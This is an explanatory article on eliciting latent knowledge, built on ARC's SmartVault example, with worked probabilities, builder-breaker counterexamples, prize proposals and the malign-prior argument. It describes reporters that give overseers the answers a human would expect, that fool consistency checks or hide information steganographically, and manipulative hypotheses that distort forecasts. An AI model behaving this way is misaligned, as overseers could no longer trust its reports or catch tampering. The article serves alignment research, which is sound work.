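# Dishonest reporters and malign world models in eliciting latent knowledge

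## What are the predictor and the reporter, and how can each one fail?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including things its users cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on making AI systems safe. Knowledge is latent when a system uses it to do its job but does not show it in its ordinary output. For example, a system that forecasts video may have to work out that somebody has interfered with the camera to forecast correctly what the camera will record, but it outputs only the video.

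Users can rely on such a system's answers only if its picture of the world is sound and the part that answers questions conveys that picture faithfully. Either can fail without the other, and people easily confuse the two failures because the user gets a wrong answer both times.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues set most of their discussion in an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has a camera and many sensors and actuators (devices that move or switch things). The owners can watch the room on camera, but they do not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so they have an AI do it.

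The core of this AI is a *predictor*, a model trained to forecast observations. Given the footage so far and a sequence of actions the SmartVault might carry out, it forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. A *planner* uses these forecasts to choose actions. People judge whether forecast videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the planner searches for an action sequence whose forecast footage that model would rate highly. For simplicity, the search can be brute force. A real system would use a cleverer method, but the ARC team thinks this would not change the basic picture.

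Some action sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but for many others the owners can judge only by the forecast footage. The planner searches for a plan whose footage shows a safe diamond. Swapping the diamond for a fake, or feeding the camera a false picture, produces such footage just as well as keeping thieves out. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an account for general readers, gives a low-tech example in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leaves with the stone. The people watching the screen approve, and training strengthens whatever behaviour let the theft happen. The thief need not have outwitted the AI, because the owners had set the planner to find good-looking footage and it did so.

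Christiano and colleagues think it is worth adding more instruments, such as cameras that watch other cameras or a guard who goes in and looks, but they decline to rely on them. A system that can find plans too complicated for anyone to follow may also find one that defeats all the instruments together. They count even a human inspector as another sensor, since the SmartVault might incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report itself. They also dislike that the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

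The developers instead add a *reporter*, an extra output stage (a "head" in neural network terms) that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the screen is going to show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the computation behind a correct forecast must include the tampering somewhere, unless the forecast was right by luck. The reporter's answers draw on the same computation as the predicted video. If the reporter answers that the diamond is gone, the owners can reject the plan without understanding how the trick would have worked. The Alignment Research Center's later follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to separate forecasts in which the diamond really stays in the vault from forecasts in which tampering makes it seem to stay.

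### What it means for a predictor to believe something

Talk of a predictor's beliefs needs some definition, and Christiano and colleagues supply one by assuming that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net* (short for Bayesian network). This is a diagram of facts and their influences on one another. Each node stands for something that could turn out in different ways: whether the diamond is in the room, what voltage a wire carries, what the second half of the video shows. An arrow runs from a node to whatever depends on it, and the nodes at the tails of the arrows into a node are its parents. Every node carries a table that gives the probability of each of its values for each setting of its parents. Multiplying the entries together gives a probability for any complete state of the world:

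P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) bases its formal treatment of ELK on the same definition. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the nodes it has information about (the first part of the video and the proposed actions) and computes the resulting probabilities of different values for all the other nodes. This can be very hard, because it amounts to finding the best explanations for what the camera has shown.

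Whether a fact is latent depends on the observer. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. In ELK, the facts that matter are those latent for the person asking the questions. The AI may observe them directly, or it may draw better inferences from the same observations the person has.

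Real neural networks will not reason as tidily as a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this but still assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net, because a method that fails on such a simple predictor can't be counted on to work on a messier one.

A *prior* is the probability of something before a given piece of evidence comes in, and a *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The two can be far apart. In one of their examples, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. There is a 1% chance that it stops him, and a 1% chance that its actions tamper with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The prior probability of tampering is therefore 1%. The diamond looks safe on screen about 2% of the time, and tampering is the reason in half of those cases. The posterior probability of tampering, after seeing the diamond safe on screen, is therefore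 about 50%.

Now suppose that the SmartVault's actions include repeatedly reading one location in memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and so be a first step towards corrupting the camera. A predictor that models this effect assigns a 49% chance to tampering and still assigns 1% to stopping the robber. A person who notices the memory accesses, but does not see what they are for, still assigns 1% to each. Given footage of a safe diamond, the predictor's probability of tampering rises to about 98% (49 parts in 50), while the person's rises to 50%. The difference comes entirely from their models of the world, since both have the same evidence.

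A *hypothesis* here is a complete account of how the observations might come about, specific enough to assign a probability to any possible observation. A predictor can hold many hypotheses at once, each with a weight, and its overall belief is their weighted average. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their imagined predictor starts with a prior over entire histories of the grid. It removes every history that conflicts with the observations so far and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, which gives the posterior. The humans see only coarse counts of living cells, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that travels diagonally. When someone asks how likely such an object is to be at a given place and time, the honest reporter adds up the posterior probability of every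 history in which the matching pattern of cells appears there. The honest answer therefore takes all the remaining hypotheses into account, even when they disagree.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

The honest reporter, called the *direct translator*, converts the predictor's beliefs into human terms. People have their own model of the world, with nodes for the things they care about, and the direct translator fills in those nodes from the predictor's. A person might track a diamond with one node whose possible values are "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack", and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator then searches those points for the diamond and selects the person's option that covers its location. Researchers call the search for such correspondences *ontology identification*.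 The Alignment Research Center announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes mapping between the AI's model and the human's as the core difficulty.

The *human simulator* is the dishonest reporter. It ignores nearly everything inside the predictor. It computes what a person would conclude from seeing the actions, the earlier footage and the forecast video, and gives that as its answer. In the corrupted-memory case, where the screen shows a safe diamond, the direct translator reports a 98% chance of tampering and the human simulator reports 50%. If a human observer would never think of the method of tampering, the human simulator's figure drops close to zero while the direct translator's stays the same. "Dishonest" here means that the reporter's answer doesn't match the predictor's belief, and doesn't imply that the reporter intends to deceive.

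The two reporters give the same answers when people can see for themselves what happened. Developers can train a reporter only on questions whose answers they can judge, so they cannot tell from a perfect training record which of the two they have.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), a paper on teaching models to generalise to stricter oversight, still explains ELK using the direct translator and the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues prefer the broader term "evaluation simulator", because the checker whose verdicts a model learns to reproduce may not be a person.

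### Honest answers that are false

A direct translator guarantees only that its answer matches the predictor's belief. Friedl and colleagues therefore call an answer truthful if it agrees with the facts, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the system's own model, given what the system has observed.

They illustrate the gap with football referees who must rule on offside with help from their linesmen. One referee has linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he passes on a call that happens to be wrong. He has been honest, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who never make a mistake, but he is convinced they have taken bribes. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he disregards them and rules it out. He has been honest too. He had all the information he needed, but his false picture of the world kept him from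 using it.

Any predictor will sometimes be mistaken, like the first referee. Christiano and colleagues describe such a case, in which a human operator's trick fools even the AI, so the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. A *malign world model* is closer to the suspicious referee's problem, but the error also serves a purpose. It arises when *manipulative hypotheses* distort the predictor's own beliefs. These are components of the predictor that forecast well in order to gain weight, then skew particular forecasts towards some goal. Paul Christiano has argued that a broad enough collection of candidate explanations will include some that contain agents with their own aims. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes how a former sceptic came to partly accept this view.

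Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough agent's best guesses will always be correct if its observations are enough to settle the question, so that honest answers and true ones are the same. The theorem does not rule out this failure, because full capability, as they define it, means acting optimally under every possible shift in the environment. A manipulative hypothesis needs only a good record of past forecasts to gain weight, and such a record falls well short of that standard.

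The predictor and the reporter can fail independently, so there are four combinations. In this table, "sound" means that no manipulation has distorted the predictor's beliefs, though the predictor can still be wrong.

| | Honest reporter (direct translator) | Dishonest reporter (human simulator) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound predictor** | The user hears what the predictor believes, which is the best available estimate of the truth. | The user hears what a person would conclude from the footage, although the predictor's belief is better. |
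| **Manipulated predictor** | The user hears an accurate account of a distorted belief. | The user hears what a person would conclude from the footage, and the distorted belief goes unreported. |

Repairing the reporter moves a system from the right-hand column to the left. It leaves the system in the same row.

### One theft with numbers

The following example and its figures are invented to illustrate the difference. A thief has taken the diamond and rigged the camera so that the screen still shows it. The owner asks the reporter how likely it is that a theft has occurred.

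In case A, the reporter fails. The predictor correctly assigns theft a probability of 99%, but the reporter is a human simulator, so it gives the answer a person watching this footage would give, which is 1%. A direct translator attached to the same predictor would have answered 99%.

In case B the reporter is a direct translator and the fault lies in the predictor. Suppose the predictor's belief is a blend of just two hypotheses, one sound and one manipulative, each a computer program that forecasts observations. One well-known rule for weighting hypotheses before any data arrive is the *universal prior*, named after Ray Solomonoff, which covers all computable explanations of data. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes it, each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. The prior is an idealisation that keeps the arithmetic simple. No real predictor can compute it in full,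 and nobody supposes that a neural network stores a list of weighted programs.

Suppose the sound hypothesis is 20 bits long and gives theft a probability of 99%, while the manipulative one is 15 bits long and gives it 1%. The five-bit difference makes the odds 2⁵, or 32 to 1, in favour of the manipulative hypothesis. Real programs would be much longer, but only the difference in length affects the odds. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* roughly estimates that it would take 10 to 1,000 bytes just to specify a simple universe that could give rise to agents.

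Evidence then changes the odds by Bayes' rule, which is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under the manipulative hypothesis ÷ its probability under the sound hypothesis)

Until today the two hypotheses have agreed about everything the predictor has observed. Each past observation was as probable under one as under the other, so each multiplied the odds by exactly one. After a million good forecasts the odds are still 32 to 1. The manipulative hypothesis holds 32/33 of the weight, about 97%, and the sound one holds the remaining 3%. The predictor's overall belief in theft is the weighted average:

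(32/33 × 1%) + (1/33 × 99%) ≈ 4%

An honest reporter therefore answers 4%, adding up over hypotheses as in the Game of Life. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, an honest reporter gives the single most probable value instead of a percentage, so its answer would be that there has been no theft. The owner gets false reassurance even though the reporter is working perfectly.

If the manipulated predictor were paired with a human simulator, the owner would hear 1%, as in case A. So of the four combinations in the table, only a sound predictor with an honest reporter produces a warning, at 99%. The other three give 1%, 4% and 1%, and an owner who hears one of those figures has little evidence about what has gone wrong, or whether anything has.

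More data can correct case B only if the two hypotheses predict it differently. Suppose the owner keeps watching the screen. Under the sound hypothesis, it shows a diamond because the thief rigged the camera, while under the manipulative hypothesis the diamond is most probably there. Both hypotheses make the footage equally probable, so the odds stay at 32 to 1 however long the owner watches. Further training on footage doesn't help either, because both hypotheses make the same forecasts and earn the same score.

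But if an inspector who cannot be fooled opens the vault and finds it empty, each hypothesis gives this discovery the same probability that it gave to theft. The odds become 32 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.32 to 1, and the weight of the manipulative hypothesis drops from 97% to about 24%. If a similar theft followed, and the manipulative hypothesis again gave it a probability of 1% and the other hypothesis 99%, the honest reporter would now put the probability of theft at about 75%. Finding the vault empty a second time would cut the weight of the manipulative hypothesis to about 0.3%.

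This correction comes only after the diamond is gone. It also needs an observation that the thief cannot fake. If the thief can forge the inspector's report, then, as with the footage, both hypotheses predict a report that finds nothing wrong, and reading it doesn't change how much weight each hypothesis gets. A manipulative hypothesis whose forecasts were skewed only where no inspection would follow would never lose any weight.

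In case A, the predictor needs no correction, because its 99% was right. The same inspection instead reveals that the reporter's 1% was wrong, and it gives the developers one question on which a direct translator would have scored better than their human simulator.

The two cases also differ in where the truth is found. In case A, the predictor's overall belief is true, and a better reporter reading the same internal state would recover it. In case B, the overall belief is false, and only a component with about 3% of the weight is correct. A faithful reporter has no reason to single out that component, since the predictor's own weighting implies that it is very probably wrong. It is not obvious that such a predictor "knows" about the theft at all, which matters because Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model unambiguously knows that another answer is better.

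## Why might a reporter misstate what a sound predictor knows?

In case A, the reporter answered 1% although its predictor had the right figure, 99%. Ordinary training can produce such a reporter without any developer intending it, because a human simulator can score as well in training as a direct translator.

### Why the two reporters score the same

A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers, or *parameters*, to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels in the training data. The standard method, *gradient descent*, does this in many small steps. For a reporter, the labels are human answers. Christiano and colleagues start with the plan most developers would try first. A weak AI runs the SmartVault, so that people can follow everything that happens by using the footage and the list of actions, and the reporter trains on their answers to questions about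 it. The developers then hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI chooses the actions.

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers wherever the labels are correct. If every training label is correct, they have the same loss on every example, so the loss doesn't favor either. Which one training produces then depends on the *inductive bias* of the training method, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. It is reasonable to hope that this bias favors the direct translator, because the predictor has already inferred what is going on, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

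A single wrong label can break the tie in favour of the human simulator. Suppose that in one scene out of thousands, a thief's trick fools the labellers, who record that the diamond is safe. The human simulator makes the same mistake and keeps its perfect score, while the direct translator reports the theft and is marked wrong. This only works if the mistake is predictable. Friedl and colleagues distinguish systematic mistakes from random ones, which leave no pattern to copy, and under which honest answers may still earn the most reward on average.

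Christiano and colleagues expect labelling errors to be manageable. Developers could penalise only answers that people are confident are wrong, or train a second AI to point out how a label might be mistaken. They could also look for the few examples that influence the reporter unusually strongly and recheck them. If a reporter needs only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is low enough. They worry more about the tie, because it remains even when every label is correct. A training method that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate some errors.

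### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for such a method by playing a game between two roles. A *builder* proposes a way of training the reporter. A *breaker* then describes a situation in which that method might fail, including how the predictor works inside. The builder says what the desired reporter would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder may object that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. If the objection fails, the builder must propose a new method.

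The breaker only has to describe a possible situation. The ARC team chose this severe standard because a method that works on today's systems may stop working soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another. The game also lets two people reject many ideas on paper in the time it would take to test one. Christiano put the chance that a solution meeting this standard exists at perhaps 50%.

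The breaker wins only when the model gives a wrong answer to a concrete question it understands, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and knows that the answer is wrong. Every winning case therefore contains a predictor that has the facts right. In the clearest case, the predictor correctly forecasts the visible effects of an event while its reporter denies that the event took place.

### Better-informed labellers

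Training would favor the direct translator over the human simulator if the data included scenes that only the direct translator labels correctly. One way to get such data is to have a trusted person operate the SmartVault by hand, try to deceive watching colleagues, and then label the scene. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this scene wrong, while the direct translator gets it right unless the trick also fooled the predictor.

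The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter recognises every trick that both the operator and the predictor understand, so the direct translator no longer outperforms it on any training example. The reporter fails only later, when a superhuman AI corrupts the camera's memory through some property of transistors that no human knows about.

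The builder can then try to expand what humans know. Under proposals such as debate and iterated amplification, AI assistants help people with hard problems by splitting them into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that these assistants work and are honest. They object that science acquires knowledge differently from gradient descent, and may need far more computation to reach some of what the predictor learned. For example, AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train. They want a solution that takes only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, because developers in a hurry would otherwise skip it. Within that limit, even well-assisted people may understand less than the predictor,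 and a reporter that simulates those people will miss the same things they would.

A more speculative method, *imitative generalization*, searches directly for the change to people's model of the world that would let them forecast best. This could close the gap in knowledge, but the resulting model might have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it would forecast very well but still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. They would have to translate the new model into their old concepts, which is the problem they began with.

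The human operator and the AI assistants are meant to help the labellers understand the world as well as the predictor does. This is the right goal only if the predictor understands the world correctly.

### Penalties on the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data will not be enough, and turn to features of the reporter other than its answers. A *regularizer* adds a penalty for some such feature to the loss:

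total loss = loss on the questions + (weight × penalty)

If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. The builder must find a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

One possible reason is that the direct translator can be a more complex program than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, but its size doesn't depend on the predictor. The translator only needs to know how each human concept appears in the predictor, but it grows as the predictor does. If a reporter has to count the people in a room and the predictor reasons about molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer lengthens the translation, until it is longer than a description of human thinking. Christiano and colleagues check this in the Game of Life, where the translator must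 store every cell of a pattern to recognise an object. They argue that the rules people use for the object's behaviour grow more slowly than the pattern does, so for large enough objects the simulator is the simpler program.

Penalising computation time also seems to favour honesty, since the translator looks up what the predictor has already inferred, while the simulator must reason through the human model to answer even one question. Size is a problem here too, because looking something up may be slow if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes. Christiano and colleagues still find this penalty more promising than a penalty on complexity, because human-style inference can also become very hard, and the translator can reuse work that the predictor has done. To exploit this, the training set would need questions that are hard for the simulator but easy for the translator. A question about an encrypted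 message would not help, because neither could answer it. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone could assemble such a training set.

The two reporters also read different parts of the predictor. The human simulator needs the forecast video, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator can read the facts about the diamond earlier, or "upstream". Suppose a robber puts a false picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the picture later rips. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has inferred the theft, but the human simulator also needs the predictor to have computed whether the picture will rip. So the builder penalizes the reporter for all the computation needed to reach the parts of the predictor it reads, plus any computation of its own.

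The breaker then changes the order of events so that the robber first rigs the camera in a way nobody could ever notice, and steals the diamond only if the rigging succeeds. Once it succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though its fate is not yet settled. The quickest reporter answers "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If that shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty encourages it.

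The builder can also use the fact that a translator works with only one predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, the translator might test whether node 38 equals node 187, which would be meaningless in a different predictor. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents video in the same way, so penalising reporters that are compatible with many predictors should count against it. But a human simulator can include a spot check that makes it output nonsense unless it is attached to the expected predictor, which leaves it compatible with only one. It then has to memorise what that predictor looks like, which takes little information if the predictor is huge but simple to describe, as a simulation of countless atoms under a few physical laws would be.

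These penalties depend on how the reporter reads the predictor's beliefs. A reporter that reads a false belief upstream, quickly and with a short program receives no larger penalty than one that reads a true belief in the same way.

### Strange correlations

The remaining penalty compares a reporter's answers across many situations. People might notice two nearly identical scenes, one with obvious tampering and the other with hidden tampering. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case looks like a human simulator.

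Christiano and colleagues give a subtler example, in which the SmartVault makes memory accesses that raise the predictor's probability of tampering to 49% but leave a person's at 1%. The SmartVault also has a 1% chance of stopping the robber, so the predictor expects footage of a safe diamond about 50% of the time, while a person would expect it 2% of the time.

The developers ask each reporter about many futures drawn from the predictor's forecasts. In about half of them, the diamond looks safe. For these, the human simulator reproduces a person's reasoning that either somebody tampered with the camera or the diamond really is safe, and it gives each explanation a probability of 50%. In the other futures the diamond is visibly gone, so neither explanation applies. Across all the futures, the human simulator's average probabilities for tampering and for a safe diamond are therefore about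 25% each. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the footage. The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities.

| When the memory accesses occur | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Diamond really safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both together | about 0.25% | about 0.5% |
| Both together, if the two were independent | about 6% | about 0.5% |

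Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for both reporters in the "both together" row. By the method they use to get the 25%, the human simulator's figure should be about 0.25%, because a person gives "both" about 0.5% after seeing a safe diamond, and only half of the futures show one. Their point still holds. In the human simulator's answers, tampering and a safe diamond exclude each other far more than they should, and nothing about the vault explains this. The pattern comes from feeding the predictor's forecasts into a human model that would have made different ones. A penalty on such patterns would therefore favour the direct translator. If people overestimated the chance of safe-looking footage instead of underestimating it, the false correlation would have the opposite sign, so the developers must first find out which error the human model makes.

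A dishonest reporter can correct for this by starting with the human simulator's answers, searching for pairs of facts that would look suspiciously related, and shifting its answers to cancel the relation. It might even pass the test more comfortably than the direct translator does. To shift its answers in the right direction, it needs information about where the human model goes wrong. Running the full predictor many times to get that information would be slow, but a model of intermediate size might reveal the same errors. If the human model has N nodes and the predictor has 10¹² × N, a model with 2N nodes would take almost no computation by comparison.

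Christiano and colleagues do not regard this reply as conclusive. Some consistency test might still make lying harder than honesty, much as two suspects find it harder to keep a false story straight when the police question them separately. The researchers were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent story. Turning this into a training method requires a definition of what counts as a reason, which they did not have. In its later work on mechanistic anomaly detection, the Alignment Research Center was still looking for an adequate notion of "explanation", in a sense weaker than proof.

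The correlation test also relies on the predictor's 49% being roughly right. If that figure were badly wrong, the direct translator would repeat it, and its answers would show no false correlation.

### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry had to survive all the counterexamples published so far, so that the breaker would need to assume something new to defeat it, but it did not have to solve the problem. The contest offered up to $50,000 for a single proposal. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, with awards totalling $274,000. ARC had already thought of most of the approaches and published a counterexample to every winning family, so the prizes are better evidence of how many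 people arrive at the same ideas than of progress towards a solution.

The largest group of winners wanted to train a reporter whose answers are useful to a second AI, which might, for example, have to guess the predictor's internal state from those answers alone. The human simulator discards most of that state, so its answers should be of little help. But a reporter can hide information in innocent-looking answers, a technique called *steganography*. It might encode data in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Entrants responded by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC then pointed to facts that the rest of the scene does not determine, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A reporter could encode information in its statements about these facts. Builders can ban questions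 about the moon, but the reporter could also encode information in its answer about whether tampering has occurred, when the footage cannot settle that question. One entrant, in *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, accepts that such hidden information is the biggest flaw in the proposal.

Sam Marks proposed that the reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. Suppose a thief puts a false picture in front of the camera in a series of robberies, taking one second the first time, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth robbery, he puts the picture up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record him doing it. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth robberies. The human simulator reports a theft in the first nine and a safe diamond in the tenth. But a small change is hard to define. The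 obvious measure is a small change in the predictor's internal state, but a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and the small change of inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. With such a predictor, a small change in internal state could make the honest reporter's answers change abruptly.

Abram Demski's proposal uses the reporter to run experiments on the predictor. People question the reporter about a scene, then pick one answer and ask what would follow if it were different, for instance if the diamond had gone. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give the new answer, and the predictor recomputes everything that depends on what has changed. People then ask the reporter more questions and judge whether the new answers make sense together. With a direct translator, the change should have the consequences people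 expect, because the translator reads the facts that give rise to the footage. A human simulator reads the footage itself, which comes at the end of the computation, so changing it affects little else.

ARC gives two ways this could fail. First, the predictor might hold a long list of claims in an order that depends on what it detected first, so that no fact has a definite place and there is no clean way to change one without altering the rest. Second, the reporter could fake the experiment. It checks one particular spot in the predictor and simulates a human as long as that spot looks normal. If the spot has changed, the reporter treats the change as a coded message describing the imagined event and simulates a person answering questions about that event. Writing such a message is a smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's picture of the world, so the search selects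 the message, and every later answer sounds plausible.

Other winners suggested training a series of reporters alongside a series of gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor would be simple enough for honesty to be the easiest policy, and each later reporter would need only a small update to stay honest. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers have a similar hope for honesty in general. The approach could fail if a predictor acquires a new way of modelling the world, even one that it gives little weight at first. The reporter must then learn a new translation all at once, and simulating a human may be easier than translating for that part.

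Even where these schemes work, they reward a faithful report of the predictor's internal state, whether or not its beliefs are true.

### Many reporters and one alarm

Christiano and colleagues also say that if they had a powerful AI and very little time, they would train many reporters with different penalties, architectures and data sources. They would treat a plan as dangerous if even one reporter flagged tampering.

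This advice depends on reporters tending to fail in one direction. A reporter that does well in training and badly afterwards has most likely drifted towards giving the answers a person would give. An alarm that no person would have raised cannot come from simulating a human, so it deserves attention even when all the other reporters disagree. The developers then need only one reporter that detects any given trick, and they can try risky training methods without much fear that one bad choice will spoil the whole set. The argument fails if they reward any reporter for raising alarms or for differing from the rest, since that reward could then have produced the alarm.

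Several entrants in the prize contest proposed the opposite rule of keeping the reporters that agree with one another. The Alignment Research Center rejected it because agreement helps only if some of the reporters are already honest. If training tends to produce human simulators, they will form the majority and agree among themselves.

Christiano and colleagues thought a diverse set of reporters might plausibly work in practice for straightforward cases, but would almost certainly fail for large models that run searches or learning processes of their own. Adding reporters also can't correct a mistaken predictor, since they all read the same predictor.

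### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues offer proofs, whereas the builder and breaker argue from cases. They model training with a *causal influence diagram*, a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the reward it receives. Arrows lead into a decision from everything the agent can observe. They represent a change of circumstances by replacing the probability tables of some nodes, and they call an agent *robustly capable* if it acts optimally under every such change. Their running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. If its reward depends on the real weather, a robustly capable system that learns the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind" stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements and its general expectations.

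Developers choose the reward, the data and the training algorithm, but the reward can depend only on what they can observe. A solution to ELK is a choice of all three that produces an agent that can answer questions and is robustly capable and honest.

The model contains two diagrams, one for the real environment and one for the agent's own picture of it. Honesty depends only on the second. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest when, for every alternative y′,

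P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

with both probabilities taken from the agent's model. The real value of Y does not appear.

Their positive theorem shows that the honest answers of a capable and well-informed agent are also true. It builds on earlier work by two of the co-authors, Jon Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent which loses little reward under any change of circumstances must have a nearly correct causal model. The less reward it loses, the smaller the error in its model. Once the error is small enough, the agent assigns the true answer a probability above one half, which makes it the agent's best guess. The proof covers almost all environments with one decision and one reward, as long as the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's answer affects nothing except the reward. An exam fits that last condition better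 than a SmartVault does, because the SmartVault's owners act on the answers they receive.

The negative theorems concern the evaluator, the person or mechanism that marks the answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because the reward goes to answers that match the evaluator's. This result makes the argument about labelling errors precise.

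Now suppose that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who correctly labels code as working or faulty, but would miss subtle faults in code written to deceive. They prove that training may still produce the evaluation simulator if the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training data. The proof compares two goals, saying what is true and saying what the evaluator believes. The same behaviour is optimal for both goals throughout training, and the optimal behaviour differs only where the evaluator would err. This is essentially Christiano and colleagues' argument from equal loss, with the assumptions written out.

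*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves less than its title suggests. The theorem establishes that a dishonest agent is a possible outcome, but not how likely it is. It also applies only to methods that judge an agent purely by its behaviour. A penalty on complexity or computation time can differ between two agents that behave alike, so the theorem does not rule out the regularizers, whose known weaknesses come from the breaker's counterexamples. Within its scope, the negative result is stronger because its assumptions are generous. Friedl and colleagues let the agent and the developers share a single set of variables, which removes the problem of translating between different concepts, and they let the evaluator reason from a correct model of the world. Dishonest agents remain possible even then. These assumptions also weaken the positive theorem, because real developers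 and predictors may not share their concepts.

An agent that accurately reports corrupt beliefs therefore counts as honest. If it isn't a full solution to ELK, that is because it fails the requirement of robust capability. Under the positive theorem's conditions, an agent with a badly distorted model must act suboptimally in some circumstances, but those circumstances might not occur in training.

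## How could a predictor's world model come to contain manipulative hypotheses?

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that if a predictor follows the universal prior, agents living inside its hypotheses could take control of its forecasts. The prior covers every program, and some short programs describe whole worlds in which intelligent life could evolve, so the agents can be there without anyone planting them. Christiano expected the argument to put most readers off, and people have spent years looking for a flaw in it. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten contributions to the debate from 2018 to 2025, including sceptical ones by Charlie Steiner in 2022 and by a writer called nostalgebraist in 2024.

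### How the prior sets its weights

To define the universal prior, imagine every program that could run on some fixed computer. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The probability of a string of symbols x, such as the bits a camera sends, is the total weight of the programs that produce it:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Mark Xu's 2020 restatement of Christiano's argument, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains how to forecast with this formula. Someone who has seen 0101 calculates the probabilities of 01010 and 01011, then rescales them to add up to one. This excludes programs whose output doesn't start with 0101. Many accounts weight a hypothesis by its shortest program alone. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* instead uses the probability of drawing the hypothesis at random, which also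 counts longer programs that make the same forecasts.

The formula does not include running time, so a program that would take longer than the age of the universe to print its first bit has the same weight as a program of the same length that runs instantly. A short program can therefore have a high weight even if it simulates an entire universe.

The choice of programming language affects the weights. Translating a program into another language adds at most the length of an interpreter, so any two versions of the prior agree to within a constant factor. But as Xu notes, that factor can be large.

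### From a short program to a false forecast

Christiano's example is a predictor that receives bits from a camera and whose forecasts guide decisions with economic stakes. One program that produces the right bits simulates the universe from its beginning, finds the camera and reads off what it records. The laws of physics may be short, but the instructions for finding the camera are long because they have to pick out one planet, one device on it, and the way that device turns light into bits. A program that produced the same bits with a shorter description would get more weight.

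Xu uses a joke programming language to show how an indirect program can be shorter than a direct one. In "python^10", programmers must type every character of an ordinary Python program ten times, except for text inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to write nearly any program in python^10 is therefore to type that one command with each character repeated ten times and put the rest in quotation marks as normal Python. If the designers of python^10 had built in safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts the camera footage might go through some other reasoning process and take on its properties.

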